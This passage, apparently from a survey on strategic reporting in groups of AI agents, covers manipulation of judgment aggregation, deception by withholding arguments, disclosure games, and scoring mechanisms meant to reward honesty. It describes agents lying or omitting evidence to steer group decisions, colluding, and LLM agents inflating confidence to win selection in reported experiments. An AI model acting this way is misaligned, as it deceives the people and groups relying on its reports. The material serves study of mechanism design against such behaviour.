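One objection to these results is that they assume a liar knows what everyone else will report. Without that knowledge, a lie can leave the liar worse off. Suppose Alain wanted only 111 and Pierre only 110. If Marie reported honestly, the merged result would be 111, which she accepts. If she left out 111 as before, the result would be 111 and 110, and her strong index would fall from 1 to 0.

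*Strategyproof judgment aggregation under partial information* (Terzopoulou and Endriss, 2019) shows that some impossibility results no longer hold once agents lack full information. Premise-based voting, for example, becomes strategy-proof if agents lack even a negligible amount of information. The patch example suggests why. If Agent 2 cares about p as well as the conclusion, denying p is risky, because the others may reject q anyway, and Agent 2 would then have given up p for nothing.

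Conitzer, Walsh and Xia (2011), in *Dominating Manipulations in Voting with Partial Information*, study false votes that never do worse for the voter than an honest vote and sometimes do better. They find that under many common voting rules, no such vote exists if the voter knows nothing about how the others will vote.

But an outcome-oriented agent in premise-based voting needs no information. If it wants the group to reject "p and q", it can deny both premises, which never makes acceptance more likely and sometimes prevents it. Keeping the reports secret therefore doesn't protect the group from an agent that cares only about the decision.

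It may also be hard to keep reports secret among language models, because they see one another's answers if they debate before voting. Copies of the same model might be able to predict one another's reports even without seeing them.

### Whether a useful lie is hard to find

Finding a useful lie may also take too much computation. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) proves that deciding whether an agent can manipulate premise-based voting is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly as the number of statements grows. Computing the result of the vote is easy, so only a liar faces this difficulty. For a distance-based rule in the same paper, computing the result is highly intractable even when everyone is honest, so the group would face the difficulty too.

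The proof builds a case with a list of basic statements where two agents disagree on every one, so the third agent decides them all. The third agent can manipulate the result exactly when some combination of truth values makes a given formula true. Deciding whether such a combination exists is a standard hard problem.

But NP-completeness concerns the worst case. In the patch example, the conclusion is a simple "and" of the premises, so an agent trying to block it only has to deny them. Even when the formulas are complicated, existing programs often solve large problems of this kind quickly.

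Missing information can make it harder to find a useful false vote. Conitzer and colleagues find that a voter with full information can quickly determine whether a safe and useful false vote exists under many common rules. If a small part of the other voters' preferences is unknown, the problem becomes NP-hard for many rules. *Complexity of Manipulation with Partial Information in Voting* (2016) reports a similar increase in difficulty for several rules when manipulators know only part of each vote. *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (2017) concludes that computational hardness remains a valid deterrent to manipulation when information is incomplete.

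That conclusion seems too strong to rely on when deciding whether to trust a group of AI agents. These are worst-case results about elections, and some concern lies that must work whatever the missing votes are. An agent could instead guess the likely reports and choose a lie that usually works.

For belief merging based on sums of distances, Everaere and colleagues give only an upper limit on how hard it is to detect an opportunity to manipulate the result, which leaves open whether the problem is hard. They expect manipulation to be a greater concern with sophisticated artificial agents than with people, because such agents can compute more.

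## Theory of strategic reports: withholding evidence and arguments

An agent that wants a group to reach a particular conclusion can mislead the group without saying anything false, by leaving out a fact that would change the conclusion.

### How true statements lead to a false conclusion

Caminada calls this deception and distinguishes it from lying and bullshit. In his example, someone wants a friend to visit for the weekend and tells him, truthfully, that the newspaper predicts good weather. He doesn't mention that the much more reliable television forecast predicts rain. The friend concludes that the weather will probably be good.

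Caminada points out that misleading a group with a selection of true statements depends on non-monotonic inference. In classical logic, everything that follows from true premises is true, so the selection can't lead the group to a false conclusion. If the group reasons with default rules, it can reach a false conclusion when an agent leaves out an exception.

If B stays silent about the skipped module and no one ran the tests again later, the group concludes that the patch is safe, although no test supports this. In classical logic, the group would have reached no conclusion without the premise that the tests covered the module, so the company would have known something was missing.

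Caminada describes deception as giving the hearer a selection of one's arguments that, combined with those the hearer already has, changes whether the hearer accepts a claim. To make that selection, an agent needs some idea of what the hearer knows.

People can also leave out arguments without intending to deceive. Caminada worked with an organisation that warned government agencies about oil depletion. The officials he met knew the argument, based on OPEC data, that proven reserves would last 40 years. Almost none knew the counterargument that OPEC members had inflated their figures in the 1980s, when production quotas began to depend on reported reserves. He suggests that advisers who are paid to look knowledgeable gain by repeating familiar arguments, so less familiar ones stay unknown.

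### A game of revealing arguments

Rahwan and Larson (2008), in *Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation*, treated the choice of what to reveal as a game. Each agent has a set of arguments it can put forward. The agents simultaneously reveal some or all of them, and a fixed rule computes the grounded extension of everything revealed. The aim of this approach, called argumentation mechanism design, is to find when such a rule is strategy-proof, meaning that each agent does best to reveal all its arguments whatever the others reveal.

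Rahwan and Larson assume that agents can withhold arguments but not invent them. A verifier checks whether an agent could really make an argument and excludes any agent it catches making one up, much as a court discredits a witness who commits perjury. No such check is available for omissions, which Rahwan and Larson call "almost impossible to detect in practice".

Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé, in *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics*, give each agent a focal argument. This is the one argument that the agent wants the group to accept, and its other arguments matter to it only if they help or harm that one. We can apply their main example to the patch with four arguments:

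- a: the tests passed, so the patch is safe.
- b: the later run used an outdated version of the patch.
- c: a later run covered the changed module and passed.
- d: the tests skipped the changed module.

In this example, argument b attacks c, c attacks d, and d attacks a. Agent 1 holds a and b and wants the group to accept a, its focal argument. Agent 2 holds only c, Agent 3 holds only d, and each wants the group to accept its own argument.

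| Agent 1 reveals | Accepted in round 1 | Added in round 2 | Grounded extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | b | d | b, d |
| only a | c | a | a, c |

If Agent 1 reveals everything, b defeats c. This leaves d with no accepted attacker, so the group rejects a. If Agent 1 withholds b, nothing attacks c, so the group accepts c, rejects d and accepts a. Every statement the agents made was true, but the company deploys the patch even though no run has tested the current version of the changed module.

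Whether an agent gains by withholding b depends on its preferences. In their 2008 paper, Rahwan and Larson assumed that each agent wants the group to accept as many of its arguments as possible, like a politician who loses face with every rejected claim. Such an agent would gain nothing by withholding b, because the group accepts exactly one of its arguments either way. If it had a second argument that d attacks, it would gain by withholding b, because it would lose one accepted argument and gain two.

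### When revealing everything is best

Rahwan and colleagues give an exact condition for strategy-proofness when agents can only withhold. Let Aᵢ be agent i's arguments, fᵢ its focal argument, and R the arguments that the others reveal. GE stands for the grounded extension. The rule is strategy-proof if and only if the following holds for every agent i, every set S of its arguments and every possible R:

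if fᵢ is not in GE(Aᵢ ∪ R), then fᵢ is not in GE((Aᵢ without S) ∪ R)

In other words, if an agent's focal argument loses when the agent reveals everything, it must also lose no matter what the agent leaves out. This condition is barely more than the definition of strategy-proofness applied to this game, and Rahwan and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to apply.

A designer can use the graph of attacks to check a condition that makes the rule strategy-proof. One argument indirectly attacks another if a chain with an odd number of attacks leads from the first to the second. In the example, b indirectly attacks a through a chain of three. The condition is that no agent holds an argument that directly or indirectly attacks that agent's own focal argument. This works because a new argument can remove an accepted one from the grounded extension only by attacking it directly or indirectly.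 An agent that meets the condition therefore never harms its case by revealing more.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose Agent 1 also knows that another run covered the module in its current version and passed. This argument attacks d, and nothing attacks it, so the group accepts a whether or not Agent 1 reveals b.

Rahwan and Larson claim that a similar condition is necessary and sufficient for agents that want as many accepted arguments as possible: no agent may hold two arguments where one attacks the other, directly or indirectly. But their proof of necessity relies on a single graph, and the four arguments above are a counterexample. Agent 1 holds both a and b, yet if it cares only about how many arguments are accepted, it can't gain by withholding either, whatever the others reveal.

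Many useful agents would fail the graph condition, because an agent that investigates both sides of a question is likely to find facts that count against the conclusion it wants. The rule is safe when each agent knows only what supports its own case, but in that case the agents also have the least to withhold.

If agents can also invent arguments, and so replace their own with any others, the same kind of exact condition applies. To guarantee strategy-proofness, Rahwan and colleagues add a second graph condition, that no argument outside an agent's own set may directly or indirectly defend the agent's focal argument. In the graph, no chain with an even number of attacks may lead from an outside argument to the focal one. Agent 1 fails this condition because c, which belongs to Agent 2, defends a. If Agent 2 were absent, Agent 1 could gain by inventing a later run.

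### Choosing among several extensions

A group that uses preferred extensions instead of the grounded extension has to choose one when there are several. Pan, Larson and Rahwan, in *Argumentation Mechanism Design for Preferred Semantics*, prove that no deterministic rule can always do this while treating all agents alike and all arguments alike. For example, if two agents each have one argument and the two arguments attack each other, such a rule has no basis for choosing one over the other.

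If the rule picks a preferred extension at random, with equal chances for each, the graph condition no longer prevents withholding. In an example with seven agents, one agent holds its focal argument F and another argument B, which does not directly or indirectly attack F. If the agent reveals both, one of the three preferred extensions contains F. If it withholds B, there are only two preferred extensions and one contains F, so F's chance of acceptance rises from one third to one half.

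Pan and colleagues find a very restrictive condition that restores strategy-proofness against withholding. No path of attacks in either direction may connect an agent's focal argument with its other arguments, so those other arguments can neither harm nor help its case.

A group can be more cautious and accept only the arguments that are in every preferred extension, or only the largest set of these that defends itself, known as the ideal extension. The graph conditions that guarantee strategy-proofness for the grounded extension also guarantee it for both of these rules, which is a reason to prefer cautious rules when agents may withhold arguments. These rules still fail in the four-argument example, where they all give the same result because the framework has no loops.

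### How hard it is to choose what to reveal

In a dispute, agents usually speak in turn, and one agent's statement can give another what it needs to reply. *Strategic Argumentation is NP-Complete* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2013) discusses an example of a murder suspect whose ID card the police found near the scene. He says somebody stole the card, and later says he was at facility A at the time of the murder. But facility A admits nobody without an ID card, so his alibi lets the prosecutor refute his claim that the card was stolen.

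Saying as little as possible isn't always best either. Governatori and colleagues show this with two small formal examples. We can restate them for an agent that wants the group to conclude that the patch is safe.

In the first case, the agent can argue that the patch passed its tests or that the vendor's engineers logged in to the server and checked it. Its opponent knows that such a login exposes passwords but doesn't know that one took place. The agent wins if it mentions only the tests and loses if it also mentions the login.

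In the second case, the opponent can argue that the patch is unsafe because the test log is short, so the run must have skipped modules. The argument from the passed tests is then not enough by itself. The agent wins if it also says that the test system always includes changed modules, because this casts doubt on the opponent's premise.

Governatori and colleagues prove that choosing which rules to reveal is NP-complete, even though a player can quickly check what follows from any given set of rules. Maher (2020), in *Corruption and Audit in Strategic Argumentation*, reports the same contrast for argumentation frameworks. In his game, two players take turns adding arguments, and a player loses if she can't achieve her aim by the end of her turn. Under the grounded extension, she can easily check whether a move achieves her aim, but finding such a move is NP-complete.

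Maher also proves that a player never gains by revealing more arguments than she needs on a given turn, and that revealing extra ones can harm her. The agent in the second patch example could hold back its point about the test system until the opponent attacked. Good players in this game therefore withhold arguments, and the group hears a damaging fact only if the player who knows it needs it for her own case.

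Apparent opponents may also be colluding. Maher considers two players who secretly agree on who will win. The intended loser can add an unnecessary argument that defeats her own best reply. A rule against unnecessary arguments prevents this, and Maher shows that disguising collusion is then computationally harder than playing honestly, under standard assumptions. But some collusion would satisfy any reasonable rule of play. In one of his games, the intended loser has two equally legitimate arguments and only has to choose the one that leads to defeat.

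As with misreporting, these are worst-case results, and they give small groups very little protection. An agent with ten arguments can choose among 1,024 sets of arguments to reveal. If it knows the other agents' arguments, it can compute the grounded extension for every set almost instantly.

### When silence is bad news

The grounded extension treats a missing argument as if it did not exist, but economists have studied receivers who ask why a sender said nothing. In a disclosure game, a sender can withhold evidence but not forge it, and a receiver acts on what it sees. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) gives a version in which the state of the world is a number between 0 and 1, and the sender always wants the receiver to take a higher action.

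In equilibrium, the sender chooses the best available message, given how the receiver will interpret it. The receiver applies Bayes' rule to the message and rules out every state in which the sender could not have sent it.

Grossman and Milgrom each showed in 1981 that a sender who can prove any true claim will reveal all the evidence. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) calls this result unravelling. Suppose an agent has graded a patch from 1 to 5, with all grades equally likely at the outset. The group knows the agent has a grade, and the agent wants the group's estimate to be as high as possible.

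1. If the agent stayed silent whatever the grade, the group would estimate 3. An agent with a 4 or a 5 would do better to show it.
2. Silence would then mean a grade of 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2, so an agent with a 3 would show it.
3. Silence would then mean 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5, so an agent with a 2 would show it.
4. Only an agent with a 1 has no reason to speak, so the group reads silence as a 1.

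The same reasoning applies to B. If the group knows that B checked whether the tests covered the module, can prove what it found, and wants the company to deploy the patch, it should take B's silence to mean that the tests skipped the module. If B wanted to block the patch, its silence would mean that the tests covered the module. The group therefore has to know what B wants as well as what B checked.

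### A sender that may have no evidence

Unravelling fails if the sender might have nothing to show and can't prove that it has nothing. Dye analysed this case in 1985. Suppose the quality of a patch is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and an agent has proof of the exact quality only half the time. The group estimates the quality as the average given what the group has seen, and the agent wants a high estimate.

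An agent with evidence will show it if the quality is above some threshold t and otherwise stay silent. The group can't distinguish two reasons for silence:

- The agent has no evidence. This has probability 1/2, and the average quality is then 1/2.
- The agent has evidence of a quality below t. This has probability t/2, and the average quality is then t/2.

The group's estimate after silence is the average of these two, weighted by their probabilities:

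(1/2 · 1/2 + t/2 · t/2) / (1/2 + t/2) = (1 + t²) / (2(1 + t))

At the threshold, the agent must be indifferent between showing t and staying silent, so the group's estimate after silence must equal t. That gives t² + 2t − 1 = 0, and the positive solution is t = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. An agent whose evidence has a quality below 0.41 stays silent, because the group will then estimate 0.41.

The agent is silent in about 71 percent of cases, and in 29 percent of those it is hiding evidence. The group's estimate after silence is right on average, but it is too low when the agent has no evidence (the true average is 0.5) and too high when the agent is hiding evidence (the true average is 0.21).

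If the agent has evidence with probability p, the same calculation gives a threshold of s / (1 + s), where s is the square root of 1 − p. The threshold falls to 0.24 when p is 0.9 and to 0.09 when p is 0.99. The more certain the group is that an agent has evidence, the less the agent can hide. A record of which files each agent opened would therefore reduce withholding even if the group never read the files. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) notes, before testing language models, that silence also becomes ambiguous when checking evidence takes significant resources.

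These figures assume that the group reasons correctly about silence. A group that always takes silence to mean "no evidence" would estimate the quality at 0.5 after silence, and the agent would then hide every quality below 0.5. The true average quality in those cases would be about 0.42. Default rules and the grounded extension lead to the same mistake.

### Rival senders

A group can rely less on its own suspicion if another informed agent wants the opposite result. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) shows that competition between interested parties can reduce or even remove the decision maker's need for strategic sophistication and prior knowledge of the relevant variables. This holds if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, or if the decision maker is trying to advance the parties' welfare. In other settings, competition works only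 if the decision maker is also sceptical in a sophisticated way.

Competition brings out a missing fact when some agent knows it, can prove it and gains if the group accepts it. In the four-argument example, Agent 3 wants the group to accept d, so it would benefit from revealing b, that the later run used an outdated version. But Agent 3 doesn't know b, so Agent 1's omission succeeds. If Agent 3 knew b, it would reveal it, and Agent 1 would gain nothing by keeping quiet.

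Having several opponents increases the chance that at least one knows the fact, provided that they have looked in different places. If three opponents each have an independent 50 percent chance of knowing it, the chance that none of them knows it is one in eight. If all three read the same log, they either all know it or all don't, so that chance is one in two.

Competition between agents doesn't reveal information that they all benefit from withholding. If every agent earns a reward for each deployed patch, none of them gains by mentioning the skipped module, and adding more such agents doesn't help. Partly shared interests are harder to notice. Suppose two agents promote different versions of the patch, but both lose if the company cancels the project. Each will point out faults in the other's version, so the debate looks adversarial, but neither will mention a fault in the code that both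 versions share. The group would have to notice that nobody had discussed that code and ask why.

### Proving only part of a claim

An agent may be unable to prove everything it knows. *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability* (Lipman and Seppi, 1995) studies speakers who send messages in sequence and can prove only some of their claims. The paper looks for rules that lead the decision maker to full and correct conclusions even if it knows very little about the speakers' preferences or strategies. Surprisingly little proof is enough when the decision maker knows only that the speakers' preferences conflict. Lipman and Seppi's earlier working paper, *Partial Provability in Communication Games*, mentions political debates, lobbying and trials as examples.

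Conflicting interests between agents can take the place of direct proof. Suppose a test run skipped exactly one of ten modules, and two agents know which one. Agent 1 wants the group to believe the skipped module was minor, while Agent 2 wants the group to believe it was important. Either agent can produce the log of any module that the run covered. Proving directly which module the run skipped would take nine logs.

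The group asks Agent 1 which module the run skipped and accepts the answer unless Agent 2 produces that module's log. If Agent 2 produces it, the group assumes that the run skipped the most important module. Agent 2 can't refute a true answer, because a skipped module has no log. But if Agent 1 names a module less important than the skipped one, Agent 2 gains by producing its log. Agent 1 can therefore do no better than tell the truth, and the group gets the right answer after seeing at most one log.

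This procedure fails if Agent 2 also wants the group to believe the module was minor, because Agent 2 would then not correct a false answer. It also requires the group to know which answer Agent 1 would like least, which is more than Lipman and Seppi's robust rules need.

### How people respond to silence

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested unravelling with human participants. In their laboratory game, a sender chose whether to disclose private information, and a receiver then acted on what the sender had or hadn't disclosed. Participants were told that their cash earnings would depend on their own decisions, other people's decisions and chance. The researchers also asked participants what they believed about the other side's behaviour.

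Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, whereas if unravelling had worked, they would have had no reason to hide anything but the worst possible information. How much they withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to act, and these expectations were accurate on average. The receivers' actions and stated beliefs suggest that many were not sceptical enough when senders stayed silent. Withholding therefore looks like a sensible response to receivers who were too trusting, rather than a mistake.

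Jin and colleagues found this lack of scepticism when receivers did not get repeated feedback. A group of AI agents may be in a similar position, because it rarely finds out what an agent left out. The experiment doesn't show whether language models interpret silence as people do. It also had only one sender at a time, so it didn't test whether a rival would have revealed the missing information.

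## Mechanisms that reward or protect honest reports

If a group can't assume that its agents are honest, it can try to make honesty their best choice. It can use an aggregation rule under which agents gain nothing by lying, or pay them so that a lie costs them more than it earns.

### Exaggeration in an average

An agent can pull an average towards its own belief by exaggerating, as in the earlier example with three agents, but the others can do the same. Suppose Agent 1 puts the probability that a patch is safe at 0.6, Agent 2 puts it at 0.3, and each wants the mean of their reports to match its own belief. If Agent 2 honestly reports 0.3, Agent 1 can raise the mean from 0.45 to 0.6 by reporting 0.9.

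Agent 2's best reply is to report 0, which brings the mean back to 0.45. Agent 1 then reports 1, and neither agent can move the mean any closer to its own belief. The mean settles at 0.5, which neither agent believes. The same happens for any two beliefs on opposite sides of 0.5, so the group no longer learns how confident either agent is.

*Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this pattern is general. An equilibrium is a set of reports in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. If every agent wants a different result, at most one agent in any equilibrium reports a non-extreme value. That agent gets exactly the result it wants, but it usually has to misreport too. For example, if two agents believe 0.9 and 0.6, the first reports 1 and the second reports 0.2, which makes the mean 0.6.

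The agents can reach such an equilibrium without knowing each other's beliefs. Under standard conditions, they get there by taking turns responding to the others' latest reports. Language models that see one another's confidence over several rounds of debate would have the information to do this.

Li and colleagues write that people still use the mean because its estimates have lower squared error, it lets outliers influence the result, and it is easy to explain. Some groups drop the most extreme reports before taking the mean, as in skating competitions.

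### What a median protects and what it loses

Taking the median of agents' reports removes the gain from exaggeration if each agent has a favourite result and likes other results less the further they are from it in either direction. *Level-Strategypoof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty* (Laraki and Varloot, 2021) restates Moulin's theorem that, for such agents, a rule that treats all n agents alike is strategy-proof exactly when it takes the median of their n reports and n + 1 fixed numbers, called phantom voters.

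With two agents, the phantom voters could be 0, 0.5 and 1. If the agents report 0.6 and 0.3, the median of the five numbers is 0.5. Agent 1 would like a higher result, but any report above 0.5 leaves the median unchanged, and any report below 0.5 lowers it. With two agents, this median always equals the figure that exaggerating agents would reach under the mean. But under the median, the group also sees honest reports, as long as it doesn't use them for anything else the agents care about.

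*Proxy Voting for Better Outcomes* (2016) notes that no group of agents can gain by lying together under the median either. Agents who want a higher result already report values above the median, so they can raise it only with help from an agent at or below it, and that agent would be worse off.

The median's drawback is that it ignores much of what the agents report. Reports of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.99 have the same median as three reports of 0.6. If three agents with separate evidence and a prior of 0.5 each report 0.8, the multiplicative pool gives 0.98, but the median is 0.8.

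With three or more answers, the separate medians may not sum to 1. Laraki and Varloot solve this for answers that have a natural order, such as "no fault", "minor fault" and "serious fault". The group takes medians of cumulative probabilities, here the probability of no fault and the probability of at most a minor fault. In the earlier example, three agents each gave 0.8 to a different answer and 0.1 to each of the others:

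| | No fault | At most a minor fault |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Agent 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Agent 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Median | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The group's probabilities are then 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the same as Agent 2's report. Laraki and Varloot regard this as the main drawback of such rules, because when the reports line up in order, the result is just one of them instead of a combination. Their alternative adds phantom voters, with values of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 when there are three agents. In this example the group gives each answer a probability of 1/3, so every agent has an influence. Both versions are strategy-proof for agents that care about the probability of crossing a threshold, such as the probability of a serious fault.

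A median only makes it safe for an agent to report the result it prefers, which may differ from what it believes. An agent that earns a reward for every deployed patch prefers a result of 1, so it reports 1 whatever it believes. If the other two agents report 0.5 and 0.7 and this agent believes 0.3, its lie raises the median from 0.5 to 0.7.

### Why a proper score rewards honesty

If the truth comes out later, the group can pay each agent for accuracy. A proper scoring rule is a payment whose expected value is highest when the agent reports its belief. A common example is the Brier score, one version of which is 1 − (r − y)², where r is the reported probability that the patch is safe, and y is 1 if the patch turns out to be safe and 0 otherwise.

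An agent that believes the probability is q expects the following score:

q · [1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − q) · [1 − r²] = 1 − q(1 − q) − (r − q)²

The agent's report r affects only the last term, which lowers its expected score by the square of the difference between r and its belief q. Its expected score is therefore highest when it reports q. For example, an agent that puts the probability at 0.6 expects a score of 0.76 if it reports 0.6 and 0.67 if it reports 0.9.

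Some scoring rules that look reasonable don't give an agent its highest expected score for an honest report. If the score were 1 minus the absolute error, an agent that believes a claim has a 0.6 probability of being true would expect 0.52 from reporting 0.6 and 0.60 from reporting 1.

Laraki and Varloot point out that paying agents according to the accuracy of their reports is impossible if the predicted event is far in the future or if a bad decision could be catastrophic. Scoring also works only if the agent has no other reason to care about what it reports.

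### When a report decides who is selected

*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting in which each agent submits a contribution, such as a set of documents, and reports the probability that it is relevant. A coordinator selects the agents with the highest reports. Selection brings a benefit, such as more influence or more work later, so agents have a reason to overstate the probability.

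Suppose the score has weight η and selection is worth b. An agent just below the cutoff can get selected by raising its report by d. This costs ηd² in expected score, so it pays whenever

b > ηd²

If the agent believes 0.60 and needs to report 0.66 to get selected, it loses 0.0036 by exaggerating when the weight is 1. If selection is worth 1, the weight would have to be about 278 to deter this agent, and higher for an agent whose belief is closer to the cutoff. No fixed weight is enough in every case, because the loss shrinks toward zero near the cutoff while the benefit of selection stays the same.

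One remedy is to cancel what an expert would gain by misreporting. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) considers experts who care about the decision that follows from their forecast. It offsets this interest with a compensation rule, so that an expert's total payoff behaves like an ordinary proper score. The complete characterisation of these rules assumes full knowledge of what each decision is worth to the expert.

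### The Audited Pivot Scoring Mechanism

Zhou and colleagues extend this idea in their Audited Pivot Scoring Mechanism. Suppose there is one place, selection brings a benefit of 1, and a relevant contribution in that place is worth 1 to the group. Agent 1 believes that its contribution is relevant with probability 0.6, while Agents 2 and 3 report 0.7 and 0.4. If Agent 1 exaggerates and gets the place, the mechanism adjusts its payoff as follows:

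- Benefit offset: it subtracts the 1 that Agent 1 gains from being selected.
- Outcome credit: it pays Agent 1 the value of its contribution if that turns out to be relevant. Agent 1 expects 0.6 from this.
- Externality charge: it charges Agent 1 for the value that the other agents lose because Agent 1 takes part. Without Agent 1, the place would go to Agent 2, whose reported value is 0.7, so the charge is 0.7.
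- Proper score: it pays a Brier score on the report, whether or not the agent is selected.
- Random audits: checking every contribution may be expensive, so the coordinator checks a random sample, which can include agents that weren't selected. It divides the payments that depend on the outcome by the probability of an audit. With a probability of 0.3, an audited agent gets about 3.3 times the normal amount and the others get nothing, so the expected payment doesn't change.

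With both the outcome credit and the externality charge, an agent gains from taking a place only if it expects to be more useful than the agent it displaces. For Agent 1, the difference in expected usefulness is 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1. The next table compares Agent 1's expected payoff under four schemes, with a score weight of 1. Compensated proper scoring is Boutilier's approach, which uses only the benefit offset and the proper score.

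| Scheme | Honest report of 0.6 | Report of 0.8 | Gain from exaggerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection benefit only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Selection benefit and proper score | 0.76 | 1.72 | 0.96 |
| Compensated proper scoring | 0.76 | 0.72 | −0.04 |
| Audited pivot scoring | 0.76 | 0.62 | −0.14 |

Zhou and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, an honest report is an agent's only best choice, whatever the others report. They acknowledge that compensated proper scoring already guarantees this. The advantage of their mechanism is that an agent loses more by taking a place from a better agent.

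This matters if the coordinator misjudges the benefit. Suppose selection is worth 1.05 but the coordinator subtracts only 1. Agent 1 can get the place by reporting 0.71. It loses about 0.01 for that report under compensated proper scoring, for a net gain of about 0.04, but about 0.11 under audited pivot scoring, for a net loss of about 0.06. If Agent 2 had reported 0.62, Agent 1 would have needed to report only 0.63, losing about 0.02, and would have gained by exaggerating under both schemes. Zhou and colleagues prove that if any benefit is left uncompensated, however small, an agent close enough to the cutoff gains by exaggerating.

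### How language models responded to selection

Zhou and colleagues tested these incentives on 200 web-search queries, with six language-model agents competing for two places on each. They fixed each agent's documents and initial confidence, then asked the same model for a final confidence under different descriptions of its payoff. In a neutral condition, they simply asked again.

When the payoff depended only on selection, the agents reported confidence 0.218 higher on average than in the neutral condition. Of the agents whose initial confidence was below the cutoff, 95.8 percent raised their reports above it. Adding a proper score reduced the average increase to 0.070, but 51.6 percent still crossed the cutoff. In these experiments selection was worth 1 and the score had a weight of 1, so crossing raised the expected payoff for almost any gap between initial confidence and the cutoff.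 Some agents may therefore have stayed below the cutoff because they failed to work out which report had the highest expected payoff, not because honesty gave them a higher one.

A second test supports this reading. The researchers gave the agents a tool that listed the expected payoff of each possible report without marking the best one. With a proper score alone, 75.3 percent of the eligible agents now crossed the cutoff. Under the two schemes that offset the benefit, very few did:

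| | Proper score only | Compensated proper scoring | Audited pivot scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible agents that crossed the cutoff | 75.3% | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| Average distance between report and initial confidence | 0.325 | 0.007 | 0.014 |
| Queries with the same selection as under honest reports | 0.0% | 92.5% | 85.5% |

The simpler compensated scheme did better on two of these three measures. The task was also easy, because the agents only had to find the largest number in a list. Zhou and colleagues did not test either compensated scheme on models without the tool, so it is unclear whether unaided models would respond to the schemes as intended.

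The evidence for audited pivot scoring comes mainly from simulations in which a program, rather than a language model, chose the reports. When the program's payoff estimates contained random errors, false reports changed the selection in 18.6 percent of cases under compensated proper scoring and 11.2 percent under audited pivot scoring. When the coordinator misjudged the benefit by 5 percent, the selection matched the one honest reports would have produced in about 15 percent of cases under compensated proper scoring and 46.5 percent under audited pivot scoring.

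Rare audits make the payments erratic. In the search task, the variance of payments was 15 times as high with an audit probability of 0.1 as with full auditing. In a second task, diagnosing database faults, it was 30 times as high. The coordinator audited nobody in more than half of the rounds. The theorem assumes that agents care only about their expected payoff in the current round, so erratic payments don't matter to them.

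The proof also assumes that the coordinator knows and controls how much an agent gains from being selected, and that audits don't depend on the reports. It doesn't cover collusion or rewards from outside the system. Most importantly, it assumes that agents respond to payments. People usually do because they want money, but a language model does only if its training or instructions lead it to pursue the payment.

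### Peer prediction

For some questions the group never learns the truth, so it can't calculate a Brier score. Peer prediction instead rewards an agent based on how well its report predicts another agent's report.

Suppose agents A and B review a patch, and each privately judges its quality to be high or low. If B is honest, it will say "high" with probability 0.8 when A's judgment is high and 0.3 when A's judgment is low. The group knows these probabilities. It turns A's report into a forecast of the chance that B says "high", 0.8 if A says "high" and 0.3 if A says "low", and rewards A according to the forecast's Brier score.

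| My impression | Expected payment if I am honest | Expected payment if I lie |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| Low | 0.79 | 0.54 |

Honesty is my best choice only if my peer is honest too, because it then gives the group the forecast I believe. If we both always say "high", the group forecasts a 0.8 chance that each of us will say "high", we always do, and each of us gets 1 − 0.2² = 0.96. Neither of us would gain by returning to honesty alone, because saying "low" would then earn only 0.51. The group would be paying more than it does for honest reports, and the reports would contain no information.

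The method also requires the agents' impressions to be related. *Theorist Toolbox* (Koren, 2026) describes how a team of language-model agents tried to design a peer-prediction payment for honest grading. An automated reviewer rejected the design because the score was independent of the grader's own impression and so couldn't reward honesty.

The seemingly simpler method of paying agents for agreeing with one another can reward dishonest reports. It would work in the example, because my peer is more likely to share my impression than not. But suppose most patches are good, so that a peer says "high" with probability 0.95 after my high impression and 0.6 after my low one. If the group pays for agreement, I would then earn more by saying "high" even when my impression is low. The Brier payment still favours honesty after a low impression, with an expected 0.76 for saying "low" and 0.64 for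 saying "high".

*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows that paying agents for agreement can work if they rank several items instead of rating each one. Even if all the patches are probably good, an agent that finds patch 1 better than patch 2 should expect a peer to find the same. The proof assumes that agents start with no reason to expect one item to be better than another, and that each agent's impressions are more likely to match the true order of two items than to reverse it. For any given payment, an agent that ranks honestly is then at least as likely to receive that much or more as it would be with any other ranking, so honesty is also the best choice for agents that dislike risk.

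Agents could still defeat this scheme by all ranking the patches in the order they appear in the list. Copies of a language model might do this without agreeing to if they tend to favour the first item. Showing each agent the list in a different random order would make this harder.

### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction to free-form answers. One language model, called the expert, estimates how probable a participant's answer is, first without help and then after reading another participant's answer. The participant whose answer served as the help gets this score:

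log P(target answer | helper's answer) − log P(target answer)

Every participant takes every role in turn, so a participant scores well if its answers make the others' answers easier to predict.

Subtracting the second term is meant to remove the reward for everyone saying the same thing, but this depends on the expert adapting to how the agents actually report. In the patch example, honest peers say "high" 60 percent of the time. If everyone always says "high" and the expert predicts accordingly, it gives "high" a probability of 1 with or without an agent's report, so the score is 0, compared with an average of about 0.13 for honest reports. But if the expert still treats the agents as honest, each "high" appears to raise the probability from 0.6 to 0.8, and everyone scores 0.29.

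The first of Qiu and colleagues' two theorems, which they take from earlier work, assumes that all participants and experts start from the same prior. Honest reporting by everyone is then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher expected payoff. In this theorem the expert is also a player and is rewarded for accurate predictions.

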